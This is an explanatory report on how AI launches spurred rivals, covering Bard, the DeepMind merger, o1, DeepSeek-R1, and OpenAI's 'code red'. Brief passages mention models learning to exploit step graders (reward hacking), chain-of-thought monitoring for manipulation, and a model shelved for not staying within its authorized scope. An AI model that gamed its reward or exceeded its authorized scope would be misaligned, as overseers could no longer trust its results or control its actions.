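Before ChatGPT, Google didn't have a strict safety process for every AI product. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers and Google Cloud's customer deals and products, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children also required a check. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness for release, and the rush after ChatGPT put pressure on those scores.

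Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting in December 2022 of the responsible innovation group, which was in charge of upholding Google's AI principles. She suggested that the company might have to compromise to release products faster. Engineers would still need a perfect score on child safety. But she said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, where the company would otherwise have aimed for 99%. Employees said that staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products had been told not to get in the way.

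In the new year, employees objected to Bard itself. One who tested it called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted the message "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted each other or were badly wrong.

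In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Two years later, WIRED similarly reported that Google cut its responsible-innovation review short and overrode reviewers' objections.

Google denies that it ignored its own process. It told WIRED that no team involved in approving Bard had recommended against the launch. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision hadn't been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

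The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Individual reviewers could have concluded that Bard wasn't ready without their team formally recommending against it. If Gennai sent the leaders a longer list of risks but left out the conclusion that Bard wasn't ready, Google's statement would be literally true, and the reviewers would still have good reason to feel overruled. The published accounts don't show whether this happened. Bloomberg's and WIRED's accounts also aren't necessarily independent, since some of the same people may have talked to both.

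Gennai's remark about fairness is the most useful evidence here because it compares an old standard with a proposed new one, and she gave the pace of releases as the reason for the change. The remark doesn't show what score Bard eventually got. It was also about bias, while the most alarming test results concerned false and dangerous advice.

Google took precautions with Bard. It gave testers access six weeks before the public, then admitted users gradually and told them that Bard was an experiment. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Even if they were right, the deadline could have made the review worse.

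Google's responsible AI team also lost at least three people in January 2023, including its head of governance and programs. These cuts were part of a round of layoffs that affected about 12,000 people across Google and Alphabet, so they can't simply be attributed to ChatGPT. Showing whether other laboratories have shortened their testing under pressure would require separate evidence.

### GPT-4 and the merger

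OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, a week before Bard opened. Google had announced Bard five weeks earlier, so GPT-4 can't have prompted it. But GPT-4 made Bard look outdated almost at once. Bard ran on a lightweight model, while GPT-4 was powering Bing and a new version of ChatGPT. Public response to Bard was muted, and by the end of the month Pichai was promising a more capable version soon.

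ChatGPT had exposed a gap in Google's products that Google could mostly close with a chat window, some testing and a willingness to take risks. GPT-4 showed that Google's models were behind too, and according to WIRED, it made a new model urgent. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training methods secret, so Google could see how good a language model could be but not how to build one that good.

Google's two large AI laboratories at that point were Google Brain, which belonged to Google Research, and DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. On April 20, Pichai announced that they would merge into Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told employees that the laboratories were joining forces in "a single, focused unit" because AI research was "advancing exponentially". Hassabis (2023) wrote that the changes would speed up Google's progress and help it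 develop more capable systems safely.

A merger could help because the largest models need enormous numbers of chips and many skilled people, and two laboratories training separate models have to split both. Google's later reorganizations had a similar aim. In April 2024 Pichai described uniting the teams that ran its machine-learning infrastructure so the company could decide faster and allocate computing power better.

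The idea of merging the two laboratories predated GPT-4, which came out only 37 days before the merger. WIRED reported that Manyika had urged them to join forces months before ChatGPT. Alphabet also took a smaller step in February 2023, more than a month before GPT-4, when it said it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the businesses with less immediate impact, and include it in corporate costs. According to Fortune (2023), the accounting change reflected how much other parts of the company were using DeepMind's technology.

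OpenAI's launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 most likely settled an argument that had already begun inside Google. They gave supporters of a merger an urgent reason to act and made it harder to defend two separate projects. But nobody outside Google has seen an earlier planned date for the merger, so the evidence that OpenAI sped up the merger is weaker than the evidence that it sped up Bard.

The merged laboratory's main project was Gemini, which Google launched on December 6, 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4 and just over a year after ChatGPT. Google immediately added the smaller versions, Nano and Pro, to the Pixel 8 Pro phone and Bard (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023), and released the largest, Ultra, to the public in February 2024.

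Google took less than four months to release Bard to the public. Gemini took more than twice as long, even though Google had combined its two laboratories and the whole company was hurrying, because Google had to train new models as well as build a product. Gemini didn't immediately take the lead, and GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index until the end of February 2024.

In *Building for our AI future*, his April 2024 note to Google employees, Pichai said that bringing Brain and DeepMind together had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". He had ordered the merger himself, so he wasn't a neutral judge of it, and he didn't say how long Gemini would have taken without it. If he was right, Google was by then responding to OpenAI by developing new capabilities faster, as well as by launching what it already had.

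Google's leaders were still reacting to competitors in 2026. After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, Brin told hundreds of employees at an April meeting that Google DeepMind needed to move faster, according to an anonymous source in Cai (2026), *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Google was in a much better position than in 2022. Gemini had briefly overtaken its competitors in November 2025, before new models from Anthropic and OpenAI pulled ahead again. Brin's speech is good evidence that he felt the pressure, but it is much weaker evidence than the December 2022 reassignments that Google changed its plans.

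## How did rivals respond to OpenAI's o1?

OpenAI's o1 was harder for rivals to match than ChatGPT had been for Google, which already had a chatbot and mainly had to decide whether to release it. o1 was a new kind of model, most laboratories had nothing like it on sale, and OpenAI kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek still released a similar model within ten weeks.

### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

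On September 12, 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users and some developers access to o1-preview, an early version of o1. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included scores for the full o1, which was not yet available. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's existing GPT-4o model solved 12% of the problems on average, and the full o1 solved 74%. The full o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

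OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for o1's performance. In this method, a model tries many answers and its developers adjust it to favor those that earn a reward. Two charts showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising with more of this training and with more computing time per question. The charts used a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power.

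Extra time helps because a standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word). Slides from CH Open (2025), a Swiss open-source association, contrast "What is 17+8?" with a question about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. A model that answers each in one word does equally little computation for both. To do more for the harder question, it has to write more before it answers. OpenAI had trained o1 to do this well, which included breaking problems into parts, catching its own mistakes and trying another approach when the first one failed.

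OpenAI did not disclose whether it rewarded correct final answers or correct individual steps, what problems it trained o1 on, or how much computing power it used. It also hid the raw chain of thought, the text the model writes before answering, and showed users a summary instead. Developers still had to pay for the hidden text, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

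OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users partly for safety reasons. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, so it did not want to train the model to make that text presentable. But OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

Rivals therefore knew that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, and they had a handful of complete examples OpenAI had published with the announcement.

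### The reasoning models that followed

This table counts the days from September 12, 2024, to the first public release of seven reasoning models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview | Weights public at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 69 | No |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba (Qwen team) | November 27, 2024 | 76 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 98 | No |
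| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | January 20, 2025 | 130 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 17, 2025 | 158 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 165 | No |

The first imitation of o1-preview, DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, came out 69 days after it but matched it on a fairly narrow range of tasks. DeepSeek (2024) advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics tests. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the model slightly outscored o1-preview on competitive programming but trailed on graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles. A commenter on the LessWrong post *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was announced today. It's available via chatbot* found it as good as o1-preview at high-school competition mathematics, but worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

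DeepSeek clearly had OpenAI in mind when it presented the model. It compared the model with o1-preview and published its own chart showing that accuracy rose with longer reasoning, from 21% on AIME problems with fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% with more than 100,000. It also let users read the reasoning as the model wrote it, which OpenAI had refused to do. This doesn't show that DeepSeek started the project because of o1.

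The evidence for Alibaba's model is similar. In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) described it as "clearly inspired by" o1. That is an informed outsider's judgment, not a statement from Alibaba.

The time each company took to respond to o1 is a poor measure of its skill. Google and Anthropic probably had more computing power than DeepSeek, yet both took longer to release a reasoning model. They may have had working versions for months and spent the time testing, planning products or making the model cheap enough to serve.

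Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released Kimi k1.5 and R1 on the same day, so neither release can have prompted the other. The two releases probably had a common cause, which could have been o1 or the research that both companies had been reading before o1 came out.

### Work that began before o1

Most of the ingredients of a reasoning model were public before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. That November, DeepMind researchers compared rewarding a model for correct steps with rewarding it for correct final answers. OpenAI published its own work on grading steps in May 2023, along with 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. In August 2024, a group that included Google DeepMind researchers reported that a model given extra computation at answer time could sometimes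 outperform one 14 times larger.

DeepSeek had a more specific head start because its DeepSeekMath paper had introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, in February 2024. There had also been rumors for about a year that OpenAI was working on reasoning. A rival that took them seriously could have begun work before September 12, in which case the lags in the table understate how long that work took.

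This earlier work makes the 69 days much less surprising, because DeepSeek already had language models to train and didn't need to invent a training method after o1. But having both doesn't show that DeepSeek had planned to combine them by November, and no such plan from DeepSeek, Google or Alibaba is public.

DeepSeek's R1 paper, in a Chinese translation by Chiao, says that OpenAI's o1 series was the first to improve results at answer time by lengthening the chain of thought, and that how to do this effectively remained an open question. This establishes that o1 came first and suggests that DeepSeek saw itself as working on a problem o1 had made prominent, but it doesn't show when that work began.

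The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model", o1. The quoted phrase more likely refers to Alibaba's release of Qwen2-Math-7B than to the experiments, since the purpose was to use a model that could not have seen any o1-style reasoning. If it does refer to the experiments, DeepSeek was already training reasoning models before OpenAI's announcement. However, Guo and colleagues also tested the result on the 2025 AIME, which took place in February 2025, so at least that part of the work came much later.

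### Guessing at OpenAI's method

Academic researchers were more explicit about their motives. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that they had begun "in response to the announcement" of o1, and they documented their work from September 12 to October 8. Although they did not expect to match o1, they wanted to learn how it worked and to publish their failures so that other groups could avoid repeating them.

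Qin and colleagues started with the eight sample chains of thought that OpenAI had published. Harder problems had longer chains, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often marked places where the model reconsidered. Two doctoral students in mathematics mapped the structure of the model's arguments. Qin and colleagues concluded that the text resembled a search through a tree of possible steps, in which the model backs up after a wrong turn. They thought they would need a second model to grade every step to build such a tree.

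They then tried several ways of producing similar text, including tree search, a debate between two models and records of how people solve problems. In one experiment, they trained a model on 327 examples that included mistakes and corrections. It scored about 8% higher on a mathematics test than a model trained only on direct solutions. They called this the most crucial part of o1's technology they had decoded, but admitted they lacked the evidence to verify their account of how o1 worked.

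The project's November sequel, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), reported surpassing o1-preview through "simple distillation". It also proposed a 100-point scale for grading the transparency of attempts to replicate o1, which suggests that several were already under way. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) offered a "roadmap to reproduce o1". These papers are good evidence that o1 redirected academic research within weeks, but weaker evidence about frontier research, because universities have far fewer chips than the companies in the table.

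The emphasis on tree search and step-by-step grading proved unnecessary. DeepSeek also tried both while developing R1, but dropped them for a simpler method.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero from V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. It gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical result or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. Correct attempts received a reward of 1 and incorrect ones received 0. There was a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

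GRPO then compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each incorrect one gets about −0.58. DeepSeek adjusts the model to make text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the incorrect ones less likely, while limiting how much one update can change the model. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward.

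The more established method, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an attempt will turn out. Using this second model takes a lot of computation, and the prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model being trained may later reverse something it wrote near the beginning. GRPO uses the group's average instead of a second model.

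Although DeepSeek didn't show R1-Zero any examples of good reasoning, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its answers became much longer. The word "wait", which Qin and colleagues had noticed in o1's samples, was almost absent early in training and became common after about step 8,000.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

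1. It trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which it had made by cleaning up R1-Zero's output.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the combined set.
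4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

These stages added little mathematical ability. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, less than two points above R1-Zero, the simple first experiment. Most of the extra work went into making the model pleasant to use, and its score on ArenaHard, a test of how well a model handles general requests, rose from 53.6 to 92.3.

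### What o1's announcement had left out

Guo and colleagues describe several findings that readers of OpenAI's announcement would have had to work out themselves. Grading individual steps caused trouble because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily learn to exploit the grader. Tree search, which had worked well in DeepMind's AlphaGo program, worked poorly because a language model has far more possible continuations at each point than a board game does.

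DeepSeek's results also depended on model size. Its early attempts used models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A laboratory that ran the small experiments without knowing about o1 might reasonably have concluded that the idea did not work. After o1 appeared in September 2024, it had a good reason to try again with a larger model. Guo and colleagues don't say whether o1 influenced their decision to continue.

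DeepSeek also had to assemble suitable problems. It used about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. It left out mathematical proofs because a computer could not easily check them.

The final training took only about 12 days on 512 chips, with roughly 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, including making the training examples. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 excludes smaller-scale experiments and salaries, so it's closer to the cost of repeating DeepSeek's work than to the cost of doing it the first time.

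Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek did not simply copy OpenAI. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but V3-Base's knowledge ended in July 2024, before o1 came out. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which also predated o1, supports DeepSeek's account too. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score on the 2024 AIME to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary version. The experiment doesn't rule out other borrowing in R1, but it shows that the method can work without it.

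### R1 as a demonstration in its own right

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, above the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1 in September and roughly equal to the 79.2% of o1's December version. It still trailed o1 on graduate-level science. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3-preview, in December, before DeepSeek caught up with o1. On a puzzle test run by ARC Prize, o3-preview scored 76% to 88%, while R1 and a low-compute version of o1 both scored around 15% to 20%.

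But R1 gave rivals far more to work with than o1 had. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed account of the training, including the failures. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, the license also allowed rivals to train new models on R1's answers. DeepSeek did this itself with six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on R1's output, while a model of the same size scored only 47% when DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning instead. For a smaller developer, copying R1's reasoning was cheaper and more effective than repeating its training.

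Developers had built about 2,500 derivatives of DeepSeek's eight R1 models by May 2025, according to CH Open. Alibaba's Qwen team had released QwQ-32B in March, 44 days after R1. The team claimed that it performed comparably to R1 despite being about a twentieth of the size (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*).

On January 27, 2025, within a week of R1's release, Altman called it "an impressive model" in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Executives rarely say so directly that a competitor has changed their schedule.

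A release that OpenAI brought forward is much harder to find. It launched o3-mini four days after Altman's post, but he had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January. He had also said the full o3 would follow shortly afterward, yet it didn't arrive until April 16. OpenAI may have moved up other products, but it didn't publish their original dates. Altman's post is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI wanted to speed up, but weak evidence that it did. A clearer change came in February, when OpenAI started showing users more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, though it still hid the raw text.

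Meta had more to learn from R1's method, since its Llama models didn't yet reason this way. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on January 29 that the company was still digesting what DeepSeek had done and hoped to adopt some of its advances. One would expect this after a rival publishes its method, but it doesn't show that Meta launched anything earlier than planned.

### How much time secrecy bought

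Without knowing OpenAI's method, DeepSeek took 69 days to match o1-preview on mathematics and 130 days to match the full o1 more broadly. The Qwen team, which knew DeepSeek's method, took 44 days to claim parity with R1. That is 25 to 86 days faster, so a rough guess is that hiding the method delayed OpenAI's closest imitators by one to three months.

This guess could easily be wrong. Qwen had released its first reasoning model in November, which gave it a head start when R1 appeared. A less prepared team would have needed more than 44 days, so the benefit of secrecy looks larger than it was. But DeepSeek was unusually well prepared for o1, and secrecy may have delayed less experienced laboratories much longer, or led them to spend months on tree search.

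Rivals took much longer to match GPT-3 than to match o1, even though OpenAI had been more open about GPT-3. The amount of work required probably explains more of the difference than openness does. Replicating GPT-3 meant pre-training a huge model, which few companies had then done. By late 2024, several laboratories already had large models, and adding reasoning required only a short further round of training.

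Hiding o1's raw chain of thought may have protected OpenAI more than hiding the training method did. DeepSeek's smaller models show how much a developer can gain from training on about 800,000 examples, most of which include full reasoning. If OpenAI had shown o1's full reasoning, rivals could have collected a similar dataset within weeks and skipped most of the reinforcement learning.

The machine-learning writer Raschka wrote that the exact workings of o1 remained unknown outside OpenAI even after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had matched o1's mathematics scores without learning whether OpenAI had used the same method.

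## How much of the acceleration would have happened anyway?

Much of the acceleration would probably have happened anyway, though nobody can reliably estimate how much. In the best-documented cases, companies brought launches forward by weeks or a few months, and they had often started the underlying work before the demonstration. DeepSeek published the training method behind R1 seven months before OpenAI showed o1, and James Manyika urged Google to combine its laboratories before ChatGPT came out. Measuring acceleration requires comparing what a rival did with what it would have done without the demonstration, and outsiders can observe only what it did.

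### Why launches that follow each other prove little

Public demonstrations, investment and AI capability have all grown quickly since 2022. Better chips and training methods could cause all three to rise together, even if laboratories ignored each other. In that case, launches would still follow each other closely and look like a race.

Events that follow an impressive launch may have other causes. In December 2025, Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* linked three events to Google's strong position in AI: an emergency at OpenAI, the departure of Apple's top AI strategy executive, and Nvidia's public insistence that it wasn't worried. A memo supports the first link. But Apple had struggled to deliver key parts of its own AI product, which could explain the departure regardless of Google's position.

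A launch that seems to provoke rivals may itself be a response to a rival. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". These companies launch so often that one would usually soon follow the other even if they ignored each other, though he may be right about the rivalry.

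### Did Anthropic cause ChatGPT?

OpenAI may itself have rushed out ChatGPT, whose launch made Google rush out Bard. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. They said Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

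The four people also say in *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, The Indian Express' longer printing of the same article, that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. One of them said that after the rumors about Anthropic arrived in mid-November, the attitude became "we got to ship this in two weeks".

This is fairly good evidence because it includes the order of events, a motive and an earlier date, which few accounts of acceleration do. However, the sources are anonymous, were describing events from three and a half years earlier, and may have since discussed those events with each other. Having "considered" a March launch is also weaker evidence than having scheduled one. A dated email from October 2022 would be stronger evidence than a fifth anonymous source.

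Other facts fit the account. Some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface, so OpenAI had something it could finish in two weeks. It seems to have hurried to release ChatGPT without expecting it to matter much. The launch was very quiet, and Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, about a tenth of the number who used it in the first five days.

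If the four people are right, Altman was reacting to a rumor about an unreleased product. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back. Competition can therefore speed up a launch without any public demonstration, and some of the acceleration attributed to demonstrations would probably happen in a more secretive industry too.

If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until it released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, the public would have gotten it 104 days later than it did. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to Goldman. His estimate is vague, and he had reason to make Google sound nearly ready. Still, the GPT-4 date and his estimate together suggest that ChatGPT brought the chatbot boom forward by months, and probably not by years.

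### The "code red" at OpenAI

Three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI was the company under pressure. Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. In late November, Altman warned employees to expect "rough vibes" as Google recovered, and on December 1 he declared a "code red". OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3.

The memo changed OpenAI's plans. Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected the effort to last eight weeks and end in late January with a second big product update. Gemini 3 was an important reason for this crash program.

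GPT-5.2 is less clearly a product of the code red. Before the launch, press reports described OpenAI as bringing the model forward. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the rush. Garner's *When Speed Beats Perfection* said that some employees reportedly thought GPT-5.2 needed more time and that the company overruled them. Garner's account is secondhand, so it is weak support for a serious claim.

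Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but wasn't why OpenAI was launching GPT-5.2 that week. She said OpenAI had been building it "for many months" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives also told reporters that the model wasn't a response to Gemini 3, because OpenAI develops several releases at once (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*).

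Simo had an obvious reason to say this, since a company doesn't want customers to think it released a model in a panic. But the other evidence mostly supports her on how long the work took. In his December 1 memo, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week and claimed that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, which implies that the model already existed.

Outside customers, including the legal AI company Harvey and the software company Box, had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" by the time it launched. As Kahn points out, that means OpenAI had finished it before the code red. The tests don't quite show that OpenAI had finished it before Gemini 3, because Gemini 3 came out 23 days before GPT-5.2, a little over three weeks. But Aidan Clark, who led research on training at OpenAI, said the improvements included pre-training. OpenAI could not have fitted pre-training,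 post-training and the customer tests into 23 days.

OpenAI could easily have moved the launch date in that time, though this would not have made the model more capable. Simo's statement and the reports of a rush can both be true, because she was mostly describing how long OpenAI took to build the model, and the reports were about when it shipped.

The code red may have slowed some of OpenAI's research. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman told teams to pause work toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and on the Sora video app. If so, Gemini 3 led OpenAI to improve its existing product faster but delay more ambitious projects, and a count of launches would miss the delay.

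Altman soon told CNBC that Gemini 3 "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared", according to Keegan, in *Altman*. He was speaking publicly about a competitor, so this may be partly bravado. But if he meant it, OpenAI reorganized its work because of a forecast that was too gloomy. How strongly a company reacts to a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to how much the demonstration hurt it.

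OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had also declared code reds before, when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Altman expected to declare them "once maybe twice a year for a long time" (Briefly, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times*). Without Gemini 3, OpenAI might well have declared one for another reason a few months later.

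### When a rival changes its research

Anthropic's response to o1 is better evidence that a demonstration can change which capabilities a laboratory develops. Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If the three people are right, o1 changed what Anthropic's researchers worked on, whereas Gemini 3 probably affected only the launch date of a model OpenAI had already trained.

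Anthropic would surely have built a reasoning model eventually, even without o1, because most of the ingredients were public. If DeepSeek didn't need o1 to build R1, then R1 would have pushed Anthropic to build one in January 2025 anyway, and o1 can have sped Anthropic up by only a few months. If DeepSeek did need o1, the delay without it could have been much longer. This is a general difficulty with counterfactuals in AI, because removing one demonstration may also remove the later ones that would have replaced it.

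The influence went in the other direction a year later. Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding product, Claude Code, in late 2025, and OpenAI has since moved more resources into its own, Codex. Reuters doesn't say what OpenAI had planned to spend on Codex before the update.

The launches of September 2026 are weaker evidence of acceleration than their timing suggests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI had been discussing Astra publicly since early August, so Fable 5.1 can't have prompted it. The documented changes of plan that month were delays. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

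Governments can also influence a launch. Altman told employees that OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*. Someone who looked only at launch dates might have attributed the limited release to Anthropic, which had restricted access to Mythos in a similar way that April.

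### Three industry-wide trends

If demonstrations accelerate rivals, the whole industry should speed up as demonstrations become more frequent. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This is consistent with laboratories spurring each other on. By then, Google had merged its laboratories and launched Gemini, and a growing number of companies were competing for the lead.

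Moving launches forward can't explain much of the increase. A 90% rise to 15 points a year implies an earlier pace of about 8 points. If every laboratory started launching its models 20 days sooner, the index would get a one-time boost of less than a point and then climb at the same rate as before. To gain an extra 7 points a year through earlier launches alone, laboratories would have to bring their models forward by almost another 11 months every year, and they would soon run out of finished models.

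Something must therefore have made the underlying research more productive. Competition could have done this by attracting more money and people. Larger training runs and reasoning models could have too, and laboratories had reasons to pursue both without a rival's launch. Epoch dates the start of the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI showed o1-preview, so the timing doesn't support the idea that o1 started it.

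The index has also kept rising at a fairly steady rate since then. If each demonstration had permanently increased the pace, the line would probably have become steeper after R1, Gemini 3 and Mythos Preview. Perhaps progress is getting harder and competition keeps it from slowing down, but the index could look the same if the demonstrations had made no difference.

The lead on the index also changes hands much more often than it did in 2023, but this would happen whether or not laboratories respond to each other's launches. Suppose three companies are about equally capable and each releases a new best model every five months, on its own schedule. If their launches are evenly spread, the lead will change about every seven weeks, which is close to the median Epoch recorded. Short leads therefore show that several laboratories are near the frontier, but not why they launch when they do.

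The third trend is capital spending. ChatGPT showed companies that people wanted AI products, so it plausibly led them to buy more chips. But chip orders and data centers take a long time to plan, so it is hard to connect the spending to any particular launch. OpenAI already had about $1.4 trillion in deals to pay for when Altman declared the code red. Keegan suggests that Altman was worried about whether ChatGPT could bring in the cash. If so, the spending helped cause the reaction to Gemini 3, since a company with enormous bills has more to fear from losing customers.

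### The argument over ChatGPT and AI timelines

People who worry about advanced AI have tried to estimate how much sooner it will arrive because of ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), posted less than two months after the launch, began the most detailed public argument about this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano had helped develop it at OpenAI because he thought it would make AI safer, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

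Critics said that Christiano's work had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He thought the effect was small. In a footnote he added later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had cut the time until powerful AI by a few days.

He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an "overhang". People would have underestimated AI for longer, and then investment would have jumped when they realized their mistake. Faster progress later would have partly offset the initial delay.

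Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an impact because the public didn't know how good language models already were, and that people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

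Habryka then tried to show that $10 billion was a modest claim. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that this could vary by about 50% from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products and similar developments. ChatGPT would need to account for only 8% to 20% of this to be responsible for $10 billion, and it was by far the biggest AI product in years.

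Christiano had objected that if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total. He later pointed out that his objection was flawed because when causes are independent, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If annual investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Those effects add up to $1 trillion, which is consistent with a typical variation of $100 billion.

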